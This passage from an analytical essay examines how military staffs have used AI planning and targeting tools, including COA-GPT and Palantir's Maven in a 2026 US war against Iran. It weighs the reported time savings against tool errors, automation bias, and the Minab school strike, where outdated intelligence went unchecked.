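The mistakes the staff found support caution. The tools got unit names wrong, inverted phase lines (the lines on a map that mark stages of an advance), invented names for other map markings, and miscalculated travel times by 30 to 60 minutes. A commander can't rely on an estimate that is an hour off to judge whether a reserve will reach the police station in time. Section chiefs caught these errors, but the captains' account can't include errors that nobody noticed. The captains also had no second staff for comparison, so their claim to have worked much faster than most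 brigades rests on their own experience.

### The planners who kept asking

At the Marine Corps Command and Staff College, a few students had access to a language model in four of the five planning exercises of the 2024–25 academic year. *Human-Machine Planning* (Chapa and Cantu, War on the Rocks, 2025) reports that the students used it most during mission analysis and less in later steps. Those who kept using it in the later steps reported better answers.

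Chapa and Cantu suggest that a self-selected few persisted and got better results by doing so. But the average rating would also rise if dissatisfied students gave up, even if nobody's answers improved. For example, if four students rate their answers 8 out of 10 and six rate theirs 4, the average is 5.6. If the six then give up, the average rises to 8. The students also rated their own answers, so the ratings don't measure whether the plans got better.

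Many students got little out of the tool because they had not learned to use it, and others asked their teammates instead. Students were also less interested in AI's advice on their own specialty. An Army artillery officer was much more eager to use it when assigned to plan supplies or information operations. This may be sensible, since general knowledge helps an expert less. But it also means that students consulted the tool most on subjects where they were least able to spot its mistakes. The DASH crews had the same problem when working with other services' equipment.

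Chapa and Cantu recommend requiring planners to compare their work with AI's at set points, such as mission analysis and the comparison of courses of action. Planners now get AI advice when they request it, so this would bring back scheduled advice. The requirement might reduce under-use, but it can become a formality, and planners would need to write down their own view first so that the advice doesn't shape it.

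### Drawing the commander's intent

COA-GPT has changed since 2024. In July 2026, the Army took a version to Fort Irwin for its Project Convergence exercise that let leaders at several levels direct the software by drawing on a shared map, according to DVIDS. Amar Marathe, the program's manager, said that communicating intent clearly to machines across a scattered team is a major scientific hurdle.

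A drawing removes some ambiguity. "Send the reserve around the market" could mean around either side, and an arrow shows which. But the arrow doesn't show the purpose of the move, so the planner may still have to explain it in words. Subordinates in the MDC2 experiments couldn't read the purpose of a move from a shared screen either.

The Army's claim that COA-GPT cuts planning from days or hours to seconds refers only to the time the software takes to write a plan. Goecks and Waytowich estimate a few minutes, including the user's corrections. CADET was already writing plans in seconds around 2000.

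The DVIDS article gives no results from the exercise, such as planning times, grades for the plans, or a record of what commanders accepted. The 2024 test was scored, using a military scenario built in the video game StarCraft II. Goecks and Waytowich report that COA-GPT produced sound plans faster than an expert human and other AI methods. But the game's built-in AI controlled the enemy, which mostly defended fixed positions at the river crossings. Each friendly unit followed its first order to the end, so nobody updated a plan during the battle. The human feedback was the same two instructions for every plan. The test therefore shows little about how commanders would use COA-GPT against an enemy who adapts.

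### Maven in the war against Iran

The US military has used AI advice on a much larger scale in its war against Iran, which began on February 28, 2026. Its main tool is the Maven Smart System, which the company Palantir builds for the Pentagon. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from a Washington think tank, explains how the system turns a sighting into a strike:

1. Image-recognition software marks a possible target in satellite or drone footage.
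2. A person reviews the label and selects the target.
3. Another program proposes and ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it.
4. The user compares the options by time, distance and fuel, then orders the strike and watches the result.

Maven's map updates continuously, and its language model, which was Anthropic's Claude when the war began, answers questions. Maven recommends what to strike and with which weapon, whereas RAID forecast where enemy teams would go next. Outside targeting, technical specialists working alongside US Transportation Command staff prototyped dozens of apps during the war (Vincent, 2026, *Tech expert ‘embeds’ prototyped dozens of apps alongside Transcom operators*).

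US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and more than 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day, according to The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command (Centcom), which runs the campaign, said that AI had shortened processes from hours or days to seconds. The head of Air Force special operations credited AI with getting threat warnings to cockpits in two or three seconds instead of 20 to 30 minutes.

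Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, makes a similar claim about going from hours to seconds, but his company sells the product. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on how Maven had performed in the war, according to Newsmax's *AI at War* (2026). In exercises in 2023 and 2024, a targeting cell of about 20 people matched one that had relied on more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, according to a widely quoted comparison. That suggests a large saving in labor, though an exercise is easier than a war.

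The public record shows very little about how commanders weighed Maven's advice. A moderator in the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Drones and the War in Iran* noted that Cooper has said humans make the final decisions on strikes. *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the British defense think tank RUSI, calls the degree of human oversight unclear. Neither source reports how many recommendations officers rejected or changed, or how long they spent on each. Judging whether officers relied on Maven too much would also require knowing which recommendations were wrong.

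### The school in Minab

The most detailed evidence comes from a strike on the first day of the war, when two US Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children. Officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation gave an anonymous account in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026).

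The school stood on land that had belonged to a military compound, and the intelligence database still listed it as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Satellite images show that walls separated it from the base by 2017. One analyst noticed changes as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main database. Staff fed the old entry into Maven with other possible targets, and the site became a recommended target for the first day. Preparing target lists had taken staffs hours in earlier wars, but much of that work now took several minutes.

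The officials said that some Centcom personnel relied too much on Maven's AI and expected it to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. If those people took the lack of a warning to mean that the entry was sound, they made an error of omission. Palantir says it isn't responsible for the underlying data or for identifying flaws in it, and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. The company has since added a feature that rechecks intelligence and flags inconsistencies. The feature should catch some errors, but it also gives users more reason to assume an unflagged target is safe to strike.

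AI may not have been decisive, because the same database entry could have misled a slower, entirely human process. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had also removed a safeguard by dismantling most of the Pentagon's civilian harm units, which cut Centcom's team from ten people to one. No member of these units reviewed the site. If a basic check took 10 minutes per target, one person would need 167 hours to check 1,000 targets, while ten people could do it in about 17. When a machine produces targets faster, maintaining the quality of review therefore requires more human reviewers or more time before the first strike.

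*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that the Pentagon had still not released its findings by late November 2026. Larry Lewis, a former government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results of strikes. Without those checks, a military can't tell whether its tools are helping. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that early military AI reduced civilian harm in Somalia.

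An AI recommendation can be right about a target without showing whether destroying it will help. Hitting more targets has not ended the war. Cooper reportedly told Washington in July that the target list was mostly exhausted, yet Iran was still attacking US forces in the region in late November. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, argues that leaders confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

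### More time to think, or less practice

Supporters of these tools argue that they free commanders for more important work. The captains at Fort Polk called the time saved "cognitive time", meaning time to understand the problem, picture the fight and decide what to risk. Richards and Arrington, writing in October 2026, want AI to take over much of the work of producing information, while people continue to coordinate it and answer for it. Headquarters could then be smaller and harder for an enemy to find. They acknowledge that a headquarters with fewer people may not cope if it loses its network or a key officer.

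Opponents think that saving this time takes away work through which officers learn to judge. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat (2026), in *AI, Automation Bias, And The Defence Of Clausewitzian Command Judgement*, argue that commanders develop the ability to grasp a confused situation quickly through repeated practice. They describe three ways AI could erode this ability: commanders get used to deferring to the machine, headquarters that share a model miss the same things, and designers build political and ethical choices into software where commanders can't see them.

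The risk that people will accept wrong advice depends heavily on the people and the task. Brittain-Hale and Soldaat cite research in which people accepted automated recommendations 60 to 80% of the time, even when the recommendations were wrong. The West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice in only about 8% of cases. The risk from several headquarters using the same model could be serious even if every commander is careful, because if three of them consult it and reach the same conclusion, their agreement is not independent confirmation.

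*AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a game at the US Army War College in July 2025 in which a team asked a language model for a solution early in its planning. The plan it received looked reasonable but required resources the team didn't have. The players realized this only 30 minutes into the game, and even then one of them deferred to the software, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf say the team nearly lost the game because of the mistake.

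In another exercise that month, strategy students responded to a fictional Chinese cyberattack. Neither they nor the model brought up Taiwan, which the instructor considered an important omission. Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that generative AI can't make the leaps of reasoning that command requires, though they call their evidence anecdotal. One model's failure to mention something no one had asked about is weak evidence for such a broad claim, especially since the students missed it too. The first game is more useful because it shows how an early recommendation can narrow what a team considers. The brigade avoided this by making its plan before asking AI to question it.

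Much of this disagreement depends on what commanders do with the time they save. The brigade says it spent the time improving its plan, the staff college used it to play more turns, and in Iran speed made it possible to strike more targets. Only the brigade's use clearly gives a commander more time to think about each decision.

The other dispute is whether drafting and calculating are just clerical work or help officers understand a plan. CADET's users had trouble following matrices they had not written, which supports the second view. But the planner at Fort Polk had already worked out the operation and explained it aloud before AI drafted anything, and an officer who delegates only the writing loses less understanding than one who also delegates the planning.

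None of these accounts followed officers long enough to show whether their judgment declined. Richards and Arrington want the Pentagon to make one headquarters a testbed for smaller, AI-assisted staffs. To measure any decline, that staff could plan without AI every few months, and graders could compare its plans with those of a headquarters that had never used the tools, without knowing which staff wrote which.
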